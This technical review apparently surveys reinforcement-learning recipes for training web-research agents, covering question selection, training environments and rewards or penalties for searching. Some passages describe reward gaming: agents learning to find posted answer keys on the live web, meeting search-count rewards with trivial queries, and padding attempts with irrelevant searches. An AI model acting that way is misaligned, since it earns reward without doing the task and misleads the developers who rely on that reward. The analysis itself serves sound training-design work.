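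- After a certain number of steps, or when the reward stops rising, the software replaces the mastered questions with the newly collected ones.

Repeatedly testing the original pool with later versions of the model allows questions that were once too hard to enter the training set. For example, a question that the first model failed every time can enter if a later version solves it in two of eight attempts. The search for new questions doesn't interrupt training, although the repeated testing must take considerable computation.

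The team credits the refresh for the steady rise in reward during training, but it didn't publish a run without the refresh or say which success rates count as "moderately difficult".

### Questions chosen for a different context limit

A question's difficulty also depends on how much text the agent can process. Li and colleagues report that WebSailor-V2's accuracy on BrowseComp fell by more than half, to about 16%, when the limit was 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000. A moderately difficult question at one limit may therefore be nearly impossible at a lower one.

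The comparison of three context limits in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* shows how question selection can affect training, because a model with a 64,000-token limit selected and refreshed the questions for every agent. All three agents earned more reward over time, but the 64,000-token agent reached the highest level and the 32,000-token agent the lowest.

The team attributes this to many of the questions needing long solutions. If every successful solution to a question takes 40,000 tokens, the 64,000-token agent might solve it in half its attempts, while the 32,000-token agent would always fail. The 32,000-token agent's groups would then never contain both successes and failures, so it would learn nothing from a question that suits the 64,000-token agent well.

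This is a good reason to select questions using the same limits as in training, but the experiment doesn't measure how much that would help, because no agent was trained on questions selected at a limit of 32,000 or 48,000 tokens. The lower rewards are also partly due to the limits themselves, since an agent with a lower token limit would solve fewer of these questions even if it had learned just as much.

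### Pruning and replaying questions

Dynamic sampling, DAPO's filter, can't make a very hard question useful. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter biases training toward a narrow band of mid-difficulty questions, and proposes varying the number of attempts per question. The band isn't especially narrow with groups of eight attempts, since more than half the groups contain both successes and failures at any success rate between about 8% and 92%. Plain GRPO wouldn't learn from the discarded groups either. But the criticism applies to the hardest research questions, which an agent may solve only once in a hundred attempts.

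At the end of each pass through the data, Fathom-DeepResearch permanently removes questions with a success rate of at least 90%, as far as the published method shows. When every attempt at a question fails, it reuses an earlier successful attempt.

The 90% threshold can remove questions that the agent answers correctly less than 90% of the time. Singh and colleagues use groups of five attempts, so a question reaches the threshold only if all five succeed. If the agent's true success rate on a question is 80%, this happens 33% of the time. If the success rate stayed the same, the question would have a 98% chance of being removed within ten passes, the length of the first training stage.

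The formula also counts any reward above 0 as a success, although a wrong answer in the correct format receives 0.1. Taken literally, it would remove a question after five well-formatted wrong answers. The notation is probably imprecise, because the stated aim is to remove solved questions.

The software saves the most recent successful trajectory for each question. If all five new attempts fail, it replaces a random one with the saved trajectory. If the other four are well formatted, each gets a reward of 0.1 and the saved success gets 1. After division by the standard deviation, each failure has an advantage of −0.5 and the success has +2. Without the replacement, five well-formatted failures would all have advantages of zero.

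Replay can't help with a question the agent has never solved, and it keeps training the agent on what worked earlier. Singh and colleagues found that replay prevented collapse but kept the agent on predictable trajectories and made it harder for it to learn to do longer research. In the second stage, responses stopped growing at just under 6,000 tokens unless the researchers added a reward for individual search steps. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) also replaces a failure with an old success, but it first generates attempts in stages and stops once one succeeds.

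Singh and colleagues compared plain GRPO with a version that combines pruning, replay and the larger advantages for mixed groups:

| Measure | GRPO | All three changes |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA accuracy | 87.8% | 88.1% |
| FRAMES accuracy | 55.2% | 57.2% |
| WebWalker accuracy | 33.8% | 39.0% |
| Seal0 accuracy | 14.4% | 19.8% |
| Average response length | 9,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |

The changes added about 3.2 points on average, mostly on the two hardest benchmarks, and made responses much shorter. This is the best evidence here from a search agent. But Singh and colleagues only tested the changes together, so any one of them could have caused most of the improvement.

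### Balancing successes and failures

A group with both successes and failures can still be very uneven. *SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2025), a recipe from Salesforce, keeps the ratio of successes to failures in each group within a fixed range. If a group has too many of either, the recipe drops some of them, at random or by a rule.

Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds, and the software drops four of the seven failures. If it computes the advantages from the remaining four attempts, the success's advantage falls from +2.65 to +1.73, and each remaining failure's goes from −0.38 to −0.58. These figures leave out the recipe's adjustment for trajectory length. If the software instead keeps the original advantages, dropping failures makes the group's total advantage positive, so training reinforces the success more than it discourages the failures.

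Nguyen and colleagues don't say which order they use or what the range is. They report that training was unstable and prone to collapse without this balancing and a filter for unfinished or malformed attempts, but they don't show the effect of each separately.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that dynamic sampling itself creates an imbalance. They calculate how much it multiplies the average advantage of each kind of answer:

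- correct answers: 1 / (1 − p^(G−1))
- wrong answers: 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))

With groups of eight and a success rate of 10%, the multiplier is about 1.00 for correct answers and 1.92 for wrong ones. Gan and colleagues conclude that on hard questions, the model learns to avoid its observed mistakes instead of making good use of its rare successes.

The calculation is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Wrong answers have a larger average penalty because the filter removes the all-wrong groups, where every advantage was zero. It doesn't change the advantages in the mixed groups, which still sum to zero. In a group of eight with one success, the success gets +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38.

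Their remedy may still be useful. It doubles the advantage of a correct answer whenever fewer than half the attempts at a question succeed. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, it beat DAPO and two other methods by about five points on average at both model sizes tested. For search agents, it risks also doubling the reinforcement for a lucky guess.

### Questions that stay because of a wrong key

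Selecting questions with mixed results also favors some bad ones. If the answer key is wrong but plausible, a capable agent will usually be marked wrong but occasionally match the key by mistake. A group of attempts at the question will then often include both passes and failures, so the question looks difficult but learnable.

Questions with wrong answer keys make up a larger share of the training data as the agent masters the questions with correct keys. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and that the agent's answers to those questions match the key 10% of the time. The table shows the expected number of mixed groups, in which some of the eight answers match the key and others don't, from one pass through all 1,000 questions as the agent gets better at the other 950.

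| Success rate on good questions | Mixed groups, good questions | Mixed groups, wrong keys | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 943 | 28 | 3% |
| 95% | 320 | 28 | 8% |

When a question has a wrong answer key, any group of attempts with mixed scores reinforces a wrong answer. Refreshing the training set by removing mastered questions adds to the problem. An agent that does good research never masters a question with a wrong key, so the question stays in the set.

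Questions with several valid answers can cause the same trouble. If a question has two equally good answers and the answer key lists only one, even a perfect researcher might succeed only half the time. Groups are most likely to mix successes and failures at that rate.

It is hard to tell difficulty from ambiguity in WebSailor's questions. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 47.3% of them, compared with 90.2% of WebDancer's. WebSailor doesn't estimate how much of the gap comes from difficulty and how much from questions without a unique answer.

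Guessing has a similar effect. If an agent picks at random among four candidates, a group of eight attempts will contain both right and wrong answers 90% of the time, even if none of the agent's searches helped.

Designers can catch some of these questions before training. Singh and colleagues kept a question for their main dataset only if o3 and o4-mini, both with web search, reached the same correct answer and GPT-4o failed without search. This should remove many questions that have wrong answer keys or need no research, though two models from the same company may share mistakes. It also removes questions that are too hard for either model. If the success rate on a question stays flat during training while the agent improves elsewhere, that would be a good reason to check the answer key.

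### Why training rewards stop being comparable

Changing the questions also changes what the average reward measures. Suppose the agent solves 40 of its 100 training questions 95% of the time and the other 60 half the time, for an average reward of 0.68. If a refresh replaces the 40 easy questions with ones it solves 30% of the time, the average drops to 0.42, even though the agent hasn't changed.

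Dynamic sampling also distorts the average reward if the software computes that average only from the groups it keeps, because this excludes every question the agent always solves. The agent could master hundreds of questions without increasing the reported average.

Accuracy on a fixed set of questions outside the training data is a more reliable measure. Li and colleagues tracked WebSailor-V2's accuracy on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp and found that it rose with the training reward, though less steadily. This check is useful even when the training questions stay the same, since *DAPO* reports that the final training reward often correlated little with accuracy on separate validation questions.

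## What changes when the agent trains on the live web instead of a fixed corpus?

An agent may find an answer easily when the search engine works and the right page exists, but fail every attempt otherwise. The environment (the software and documents that respond to the agent's tool calls) therefore affects the reward even when the scoring rule stays the same.

### Four environments

Search-R1 searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia, while ZeroSearch has a language model write the search results. DeepResearcher and DR Tulu search the live web. WebSailor-V2 and Tongyi DeepResearch use a local copy of Wikipedia for experiments, which in Tongyi's case dates from 2024, and the live web for final training.

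| Environment | Examples | Main advantage | How it can distort the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed corpus | Search-R1 | Documents never change, and searches cost little | The corpus may not contain the answer |
| Language model as search engine | ZeroSearch | No search fees or request limits | The model may write something false |
| Live web | DeepResearcher, DR Tulu | The agent trains on the sources it will later use | Searches fail, pages change and answers leak |
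| Fixed corpus, then live web | WebSailor-V2, Tongyi DeepResearch | Cheap experiments, realistic final training | A method that works on the corpus may not work on the web |

Li and colleagues built a local environment for WebSailor-V2 because commercial search services charge fees, limit requests per second and sometimes return inconsistent results. When resources are limited, experiments that use these services are slow and lead to less reliable conclusions.

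During mid-training, the Tongyi agent also writes trajectories from its own knowledge, without any real tool results. This avoids tool failures and search fees, but gives the agent no feedback from the outside world.

Live-web environments also differ in the tools they offer. Nguyen and colleagues remove all links from the pages their agent reads, so it can discover new pages only by searching. They argue that tools that make information too easy to find would leave the agent too little to learn. DR Tulu has a separate tool that returns paragraphs from scientific papers.

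### Failed searches that count as wrong answers

A search request can time out, exceed a limit or return an empty page. If the agent then answers wrongly, it gets the same reward as for poor research. Li and colleagues warn that such failures make it hard to tell whether a bad result comes from the algorithm or from the tools.

GRPO can turn one failed search request into a large update. Suppose an agent would answer a question correctly in all eight attempts, but a search failure ruins one of them. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the failed attempt an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38 each. Without the failure, every advantage would have been zero. Filtering out groups with uniform results doesn't prevent this update, because the failure makes the results mixed.

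A complete outage can do less damage than scattered failures, because if all eight attempts in a group fail, the group produces no update. This wastes computation but doesn't discourage good research.

Like format errors, random failures affect long searches most. Suppose every tool call has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt:

| Strategy | Success rate with perfect tools | Chance of avoiding a ruinous failure | Average reward |
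|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tool calls | 40% | 90% | 0.36 |
| 60 tool calls | 60% | 55% | 0.33 |

The longer search is better research but receives a lower reward. An agent can often repeat a failed search, so well under 1% of calls should ruin an attempt. The effect matters most for agents that make hundreds of calls.

One remedy is to leave affected attempts out of the update, as OpenWebRL can do when its browser fails. This works only if the software detects the failure, and a page that loads without its main text may look like a normal result.

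### Outdated keys and missing documents

On the live web, a correct answer key can become wrong. If a question asks who holds a record and someone breaks that record after the developers write the key, an agent that finds the new holder gets a reward of 0. *Weblica*, Apple's paper on web agents, lists changed task criteria among the reasons attempts failed while its developers were collecting example trajectories.

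A fixed corpus avoids this problem but may lack the necessary document. The main risk then is that training reinforces an attempt that got the right answer from memory or by guessing, and discourages the attempts that searched properly and found nothing.

WebSailor-V2 and Tongyi DeepResearch generate questions from the local copy of Wikipedia itself, which reduces the risk that the corpus lacks the evidence needed to answer them. Projects that combine existing questions with a separate corpus don't have this safeguard.

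A language model that imitates a search engine can always produce a result, but the result may be false. An agent that reads a false passage carefully and bases its answer on it gets a reward of 0, because the answer key is based on real-world facts.

Training environments can look convincing but make many tasks impossible. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, examined 500 websites that a language model had generated for training agents. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, such as broken links or contradictory data. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible before the researchers' checks and repairs, compared with 94.8% afterwards. Before the repairs, an agent would therefore have earned a misleading reward of zero on about half the tasks. The tasks were things like filling in forms, so these rates may not apply to research questions.

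### Caching, retries and backup search

Tongyi DeepResearch sends every tool call through one management layer. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* lists several safeguards:

- **Request limits:** The software controls how many requests it sends per second.
- **Caching:** It stores results and reuses them when the agent repeats a request.
- **Retries:** It stops waiting for a slow request after a set time and tries again.
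- **Backup sources:** It switches to another search service if the main one fails.
- **Reduced service:** It keeps running when a less important part fails.

Retries work well against isolated failures. If 2% of requests fail independently, three tries will all fail about eight times in a million. But during an outage, repeated requests to the same service are likely to fail together, so the backup is needed.

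Caching saves money and makes GRPO's comparisons fairer, because two attempts that send the same query get the same results. It doesn't help when their queries differ. A stored page can become outdated, but this may help training if the answer key is equally old.

The Tongyi report calls the result a deterministic interface, but the first request for any page still depends on the live web. The report doesn't give failure rates with and without the safeguards, so it is unclear how much noise they remove from the reward.

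Slow tools can delay training even when they work. The Tongyi team puts the model and the tools on separate servers and runs each attempt independently, so one slow page doesn't hold up other attempts.

### What live training cost DR Tulu

Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu on the live web for 70 days, using about 27,000 GPU hours, compared with 136 for the cold start. They updated the model 4,000 times, about once every 25 minutes. Each update used eight attempts at each of 32 questions, or about a million attempts over the whole run.

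Search services limited how many requests the agents could send, so adding GPUs didn't make training faster. Shao and colleagues cached repeated queries and let the model work on other attempts while it waited for search results. They also saved money by using a free page reader, Crawl4AI, during training and a commercial one, Jina, for the final tests. The switch had little effect on the scores, which suggests that an agent doesn't depend heavily on the page reader it trained with.

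Scores on one report benchmark looked flat at first and improved only later in the run. A team that couldn't train for 70 days might have stopped early and wrongly concluded that its reward didn't work.

### Training with a broken search tool

During DR Tulu's training run, Shao and colleagues ran out of credits for Serper, which supplied the agent's Google results. For some time, every Serper request returned an error, and both the reward and the length of the agent's output dropped. The model still did significantly better after 1,900 steps than after 1,000, just before the credits ran out. Other credit and server problems caused further dips, but performance generally kept improving.

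Shao and colleagues conclude that training is somewhat robust to tool errors, but their evidence comes from an accident rather than a controlled test. They don't say how many of the 900 steps the failure affected, so much of the improvement may have come after they bought more credits.

DR Tulu's training setup also made it less vulnerable to the outage. The outage affected all eight attempts at a question equally, so GRPO could still compare them fairly. The agent could still search scientific papers, and its rubric reward gave partial credit for incomplete reports. An agent with only one search tool and a reward of 1 or 0 would probably have learned very little.

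The episode therefore doesn't contradict the Tongyi team's concern about unreliable tools. Scattered failures would make comparisons within a group less fair, especially for agents that make many more tool calls than DR Tulu's limit of ten.

### Answers posted online

On the live web, an agent can look up a posted answer key and earn the same reward as it would for real research. If research succeeds in 20% of attempts and searching for the question's exact wording succeeds in 90%, training strongly favors the shortcut.

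Removing mastered questions only partly limits the damage. By the time the agent finds a question's posted answer in every attempt, it may have learned to look for answer keys to other questions.

Publishing training data makes it more likely that agents in later projects will find the answers to their training questions on the live web. New synthetic questions are safe while they stay private, but anyone who reuses them after their release has to keep the agent away from the published answers. A fixed corpus avoids this problem unless it includes the questions.

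Nguyen and colleagues block certain sites in both training and evaluation, including Hugging Face, where developers share datasets. If the agent tries to open a page on a blocked site, it gets an error message that the page is unavailable. They don't say whether blocked sites can still appear in search results, where a short excerpt could reveal an answer. They also don't report how often the agent tried to open a blocked page.

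A blocklist covers only known sources and may also block useful pages. Shao and colleagues used a narrower one when they tested DR Tulu on questions about genetic diseases, removing search results that pointed to the paper the questions came from or its supplementary files. They couldn't do this for closed systems, but those systems never cited the paper.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found that leaked answers may affect up to 3.4% of usable questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions. That would be about 70 of the roughly 2,100 text-only questions. These leaks could raise an agent's score by at most 3.4 points, but some changes to the reward raise it by less than that.

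Nguyen and colleagues also reran earlier agents with a similar blocklist. On the GAIA benchmark, WebSailor's 32-billion-parameter version scored 44.0%, compared with 53.2% in its published results, and WebShaper scored 48.5%, compared with 53.3%. Leaks may explain part of these drops, but so may other differences between the runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the blocklist's effect, which would require running each agent with and without it and changing nothing else.

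### Recorded websites

Recording websites is a compromise between a fixed corpus and the live web. *Weblica* describes a system for agents that navigate websites from screenshots. It prepares each site in four steps:

1. An agent attempts a task on the live site while the software records all network traffic.
2. The software replays the session and finds requests that no longer match the recording, often because they contain a timestamp or a temporary code.
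3. It creates rules that ignore these changing parts.
4. It disconnects the network and keeps the recording only if the agent can still complete the task.

The last step addresses two of the problems with rewards, since the page can't change and at least one agent has shown that the task is possible. But it favors tasks that agent could already do, and another agent that takes a different route through the site may need pages that the recording doesn't contain.

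This limitation would be more serious for deep research, where an agent can send any query to a search engine and open any result. A recording of one successful search would cover only a tiny part of what another agent might try.

*Weblica* collected 15,600 recorded environments and used a coding agent to build thousands of artificial websites. The artificial sites respond in 50 to 150 milliseconds, down from about 1.5 seconds, but training as a whole is only 30 to 40% faster because other steps take most of the time.

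They trained 8-billion-parameter agents on either recorded or artificial sites and tested them on live ones:

| Benchmark | Original model | Trained on recorded sites | Trained on artificial sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| DeepShop | 24.1% | 35.8% | 34.2% |
| WebTailBench | 21.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% |

Recorded real pages were not clearly better than artificial ones. This may be because artificial sites let the agent try more routes, while recordings work only along routes close to the original session.

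### How well do skills transfer to the live web?

*Weblica* gives good evidence that skills learned offline transfer to live websites, since both trained agents beat the original model on all three live benchmarks. Reinforcement learning contributed more to the gain than supervised fine-tuning did. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained on their repaired websites improved on other benchmarks, but those benchmarks also use simulated sites.

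The evidence for research agents is weaker. The Tongyi team compares its local Wikipedia environment to a wind tunnel, where engineers test designs before building them. Its evidence is that the reward rose similarly locally and on the live web. This shows that the same algorithm can learn in both environments, but not that the better of two algorithms on Wikipedia would also be better on the web. To show that, the team would have to compare several algorithms in both.

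The similar curves also don't show that an agent trained only on Wikipedia would do well on the web. The Tongyi team trains its final agent on the live web, so it relies on the local environment to choose a method, not to teach the agent every skill it needs. In its report, the team acknowledges a notable gap between simulated and real environments.

Comparing finished agents doesn't show how much live training adds. DeepResearcher averaged 5.7 points more than Search-R1 in Wan and colleagues' tests, but the two also used different rewards. The gap is much larger for agents that navigate websites. OpenWebRL, which Yang and colleagues trained on live sites, scored about 67% on Online-Mind2Web with 4 billion parameters, while *Weblica*'s agent of the same size scored 35.2%. The two recipes also differ in their example trajectories, algorithms and training judges, so the environment may account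 for only part of the gap.

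## Should the agent be rewarded or penalized for searching more?

Every search takes time, often costs money, and adds text to a limited context, but an agent that searches too little may miss the answer. A correctness reward does not directly depend on the number of searches, so some recipes also reward searching, some penalize it, and others change how much weight long attempts have in the training update.

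### Paying for searches

DR Tulu has a search term alongside its rubric, format and citation terms. If n is the number of valid, non-empty queries in an attempt:

- search term = min(n / 3, 1)

Shao and colleagues added this reward to encourage several rounds of searching, and capped it so the agent can't keep earning more by adding queries. The agent earns 0.33 from this reward for its first query, and another 0.2 from the format term. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) uses the same formula but counts every tool call, so the agent earns as much for opening a paper as for searching for one.

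Other recipes only encourage the agent to search at least once. R1-Searcher rewards this only in its first training stage. F1+, the reward from Xu and colleagues, subtracts 0.1 if the agent never searches.

These terms are easy to game. Three one-word queries earn DR Tulu's full search term, just as three well-planned ones do. The agent can also ignore the results, which *Proof-of-Use* (2025) classes as a form of "tool-call hacking". A fourth query earns nothing extra, so the term sets a minimum but doesn't encourage deeper research.

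DR Tulu probably needed little help to reach that minimum, because its cold-start examples for report questions already average 3.1 to 5.4 tool calls, depending on their source. During reinforcement learning, the average number of calls fell at first, then rose slowly, and declined again after thousands of updates. The reward's search term may have limited the early fall, but this pattern comes from a single run that included the term, so we can't isolate its effect.

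*LexiHorizon* gives the agent a search bonus that grows with the number of tool calls, up to 30. It multiplies this bonus by the answer reward, so a completely wrong answer gets no bonus. The bonus is meant to encourage the agent to try different wordings when a search tool is sensitive to keywords.

This removes the incentive to pad hopeless attempts, but not the incentive to pad successful ones. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are correct, seven with 10 calls and one with 30. Their rewards then differ only in the search bonus. In a recipe that divides by the group's standard deviation, the longest attempt would have an advantage of +2.65, so training would strongly encourage longer searches on a question the agent already answers correctly.

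### Charging for searches

Kimi-Researcher, a research agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the opposite incentive. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher*, training discounts the reward for earlier steps in correct attempts:

- reward of step i = r × γ^(T − i)

Here r is the reward for the final outcome, T is the number of steps, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The last step gets the full reward. With γ = 0.95, the first step gets 0.81 of it in a five-step success and 0.08 of it in a 50-step success. The discount applies only to correct attempts, so the agent can't avoid it by giving up and submitting a wrong answer.

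The agent can still learn to stop before checking its answer properly. Suppose it could answer at its fifth step with a 60% chance of being right, or search for ten more steps and raise the chance to 80%. The table shows the expected reward for that fifth step.

| γ | Answer now | Search for ten more steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With γ = 0.95, answering now has a slightly higher expected reward than searching more, even if the extra searches would make the agent completely certain. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the extra searches worthwhile.

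The discount could also cause problems with GRPO. If a recipe discounted the rewards with γ = 0.95 and then subtracted a group average of 0.25, the first 22 steps of a 50-step success would have negative advantages, so training would discourage searches that led to the right answer. Moonshot AI mainly uses REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method that doesn't require a group average.

A flat penalty is harsher because it also applies to failures. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), a judge is prompted to score each intermediate turn and subtract 0.1 for every search made so far. With one search per turn, the deductions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, which total 1.0 after four searches, 5.5 after ten and 46.5 after 30. Credit for formatting and useful information offsets some of this.

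Such a penalty may be reasonable for the experiment's two datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where a few searches are often enough. But on a question that needs 30 searches, the agent would earn more reward by guessing immediately.

Another approach tries to reduce tool calls without losing accuracy. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes OTC-PO, a method from work on optimal tool calls (OTC) that adds a tool-use penalty to the training objective. *AdaTIR* (2026) found that OTC consistently lowered accuracy on math problems. Its own method, which accounts for problem difficulty, used 44.4% fewer tool calls than the baseline on one competition set and improved accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. This comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method and used a small model with at most one tool call per problem, so it is weak evidence about long searches.

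The best evidence for a penalty comes from *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a recipe for general tool use. It penalizes only calls above a budget, which grows with the number of calls in the reference solution. Removing the penalty lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about nine points. But the recipe also rewards the agent for covering the reference steps, which encourages extra calls in a way that a plain correctness reward doesn't. The number of searches a research question needs is also rarely known. For synthetic questions, the number of linked facts might serve as a rough budget.

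A designer can also penalize failed calls instead of all calls. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to verify scientific claims, subtracts 0.30 for the first failed tool execution and 0.15 for each further one, and also uses an OTC-style efficiency term. On the live web, a deduction like this would sometimes penalize the agent for an outage.

### Dividing by the length of the attempt

Nguyen and colleagues neither pay nor charge for searches in SFR-DeepResearch. On short-answer questions, the reward is 1 or 0, and every step in an attempt has the same advantage. They divide that advantage by T, the number of steps:

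- A = (R − μ) / (σ × T)

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. Before this division, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. The table shows how the division changes the weight of short and long attempts.

| Attempt | Each step, undivided | All steps together, undivided | Each step, divided by T | All steps together, divided by T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, 5 steps | −0.58 | −2.9 | −0.115 | −0.58 |
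| Failed, 50 steps | −0.58 | −28.9 | −0.012 | −0.58 |
| Successful, 5 steps | +1.73 | +8.7 | +0.346 | +1.73 |
| Successful, 50 steps | +1.73 | +86.6 | +0.035 | +1.73 |

Without the division, the 50-step failure has ten times the weight of the five-step failure. With it, they count equally.

Nguyen and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter agent both ways. Without the division, tool calls rose rapidly, while the training reward and the score on Humanity's Last Exam fell. The agent had started repeating identical calls. Long failures became more common even when the researchers gave them negative rewards or length penalties. With the division, tool use grew more moderately and performance improved.

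The experiment gives good evidence for the fix, but the explanation is incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues argue that long attempts dominate the loss, so training reinforces them even when they fail. But a failed attempt with a below-average reward has a negative advantage, so giving it more weight should make its calls less likely.

Long successes may be part of the cause. If a successful 50-step attempt contains 40 pointless repeats, training reinforces all 40, and the attempt has ten times the weight of a five-step success. Large negative updates from long failures may also contribute, as they may have in the collapse the Tongyi team reported.

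Dividing by length introduces its own bias. Each step of a 50-step failure gets a tenth of the negative advantage of a step in a five-step failure, so training does less to discourage each mistake in a long attempt. A necessary search in a long success also gets less reinforcement than one in a short success. Without the division, the update is noisier but follows the gradient of the expected reward more closely.

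DR Tulu weights every token equally, so longer attempts count for more. Its limit of ten tool calls probably keeps this imbalance much smaller than it would be for an agent that can make 50.

### Rewarding new searches and penalizing repeats

Singh and colleagues describe the same repeated calls but blame the reward, because a correctness reward gives the agent no incentive to vary its searches or use them efficiently. In the second stage of training Fathom's search agent, they had GPT-4.1 label each call:

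- A search is new if it asks about something the agent hasn't looked for yet, and redundant if it closely resembles an earlier search.
- A page reading is useful if it opens a new source or checks a fact against one more source. Further checks of the same fact are redundant.

Let ρ be the share of all calls that are redundant, S the number of new searches minus redundant ones, and P the number of useful page readings minus redundant ones. F is 1 for correct formatting and 0 otherwise. The reward is:

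- correct answer: 0.1 × F + max(1 − ρ, 0.5)
- wrong answer: 0.1 × F + 0.2 × min(1, S / 8) + 0.2 × min(1, P / 16)

The table gives examples with correct formatting.

| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, 20 calls, none redundant | 1.10 |
| Correct, 20 calls, 5 redundant | 0.85 |
| Correct, 20 calls, 15 redundant | 0.60 |
| Wrong, 8 new searches and 16 useful page readings | 0.50 |
| Wrong, 1 new search | 0.125 |
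| Wrong, 1 new search and 20 repeats of it | −0.375 |

As the last attempt shows, the formula directly discourages repetition in failed attempts. For correct answers, the penalty stops growing once half the calls are redundant.

An agent could still raise its reward by adding searches that are new but irrelevant. A correct attempt with ten calls, five of them redundant, gets a reward of 0.60. If the agent adds ten irrelevant searches on new subjects, the redundant share falls from 50% to 25% and the reward rises to 0.85.

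When every answer is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the credit for varied calls, just as it magnifies a format bonus. If one of five wrong attempts gets 0.5 for varied calls and the other four get 0.1 for formatting, its advantage is +2, the same as for a single correct attempt among five when the reward is 1 or 0.

Singh and colleagues continued training from the same first-stage agent with and without the new reward:

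| Measure | Plain reward | Reward based on call labels |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA accuracy | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| FRAMES accuracy | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| WebWalker accuracy | 43.2% | 50.0% |
| Seal0 accuracy | 21.6% | 22.5% |
| Average response length | 5,500 tokens | 14,500 tokens |

The labels added four points on average, and responses became more than twice as long, so the agent seems to have been searching too little at this stage. Replaying old successes in the first stage had kept its attempts short. A simple bonus for more calls might have produced some of the same gain, but Singh and colleagues didn't compare the two.

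### Small penalties for specific habits

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, train a 9-billion-parameter agent that researches questions involving images as well as text, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. An LLM judge gives the answer a score a between 0 and 1, with partial credit. If b is a completion bonus and p is the total of any penalties, the reward is:

- max(0, a + b − p) if every round has at most one tool call
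- 0 if any round has more than one

| Behavior | Effect on reward | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than three tool calls | −0.10 | Unsuccessful attempts |
| A turn that uses up its length limit without a tool call or correct answer | −0.10 | Unsuccessful attempts |
| Repeated stock phrases that suggest the agent is stuck | −0.10 | Unsuccessful attempts |
| A repeated or nearly repeated text search | −0.10 | All attempts |
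| A fully correct answer without the software telling the agent to use a tool | +0.10 | Fully correct attempts |

An unsuccessful attempt that scores 0.6 with the judge, repeats a search and gets stuck on a phrase therefore earns 0.4. Tai and colleagues don't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so these small adjustments stay small. Like Nguyen and colleagues, they give long and short attempts equal weight in the update.

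The penalties have no effect when the judge scores the answer 0, because the reward can't go below 0. An agent that guesses wrongly after one call therefore gets the same reward as one that searches carefully 40 times and fails. The penalty for stopping early matters only when the answer has earned partial credit, and the agent can avoid it by making three trivial calls.

The repetition penalty has a similar gap. It applies only once per attempt, so repeated searches after the first add no further penalty. The software detects near-repeats by dividing the number of words two queries share by the number of distinct words across both. The queries "architect house Cornish New Hampshire" and "architect house Cornish New Hampshire Salinger" share five of six words, or 83%. The second query may be a sensible refinement, and a pointless search in entirely different words would pass the check.

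The penalty for making several calls in one round is much harsher than the others. Making two searches in one round reduces the reward for a correct answer from as much as 1.1 to 0. By contrast, *Synthesize and Reward* includes parallel calls in its budget when the reference solution uses them.

Tai and colleagues used this reward throughout, so their results don't show how much the penalties helped. They also limited searching to 25 rounds, then raised the limit to 50 and later 75 as training went on. A run with a limit of 75 from the start did no better early on and later got worse. But that run kept using guidance from a teacher model, and a similar run with a limit of 25 also got worse, so the higher limit may not have caused the decline.

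### How to tell whether an agent searches too much

In Tai and colleagues' main run, wrong attempts used more tool calls on average than correct ones at every training step they measured. This alone doesn't justify a penalty, because hard questions take more searching and also produce more failures. On BrowseComp-V³, a benchmark for browsing with images, the same agent scored 35.7% with a limit of 50 rounds and 42.3% with a limit of 75. That suggests the extra searches helped, although Tai and colleagues mention blocking public answer pages only for their formal tests, which used the 50-round limit.

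Comparing attempts at the same question controls for question difficulty, and GRPO already generates these attempts. If longer attempts succeed more often, a penalty on search count would probably do harm. Lower success among longer attempts is less clear evidence, because an attempt may run long after an early search goes badly. Lowering the tool-call limit during testing is a better check. If accuracy doesn't fall, the agent was making unnecessary searches.

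Whether to reward searching also depends on the starting model. On Humanity's Last Exam, Nguyen and colleagues' agent based on gpt-oss-20b made up to ten times as many tool calls as their agents based on Qwen3 and QwQ, which often relied on reasoning alone. A reward for the first few searches could help the Qwen3 and QwQ agents but would make little difference to the gpt-oss-20b agent.

A reward term for searching that suits an agent at the start of training may also be wrong for it later. Singh and colleagues saw plain GRPO produce repeated calls in the first stage, but their second stage needed a reward that encouraged longer searches. *EG-GRPO*, by contrast, reports that tool calls fell sharply under plain GRPO.

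### When is a search term justified?

Rewarding the number of searches makes sense when the model often doesn't search at all. A low cap on this reward is enough, because it only needs to produce some attempts in which searching leads to a correct answer. The correctness reward can then reinforce searching, and designers can remove the search reward, as R1-Searcher does.

Penalizing repeated calls is easier to justify than penalizing the total number of calls. Penalizing the total is reasonable if lowering the call limit barely affects accuracy, or if the designers know roughly how many calls a task needs. That penalty should apply only to correct attempts or to calls above a generous budget, because otherwise the agent may learn to give up.

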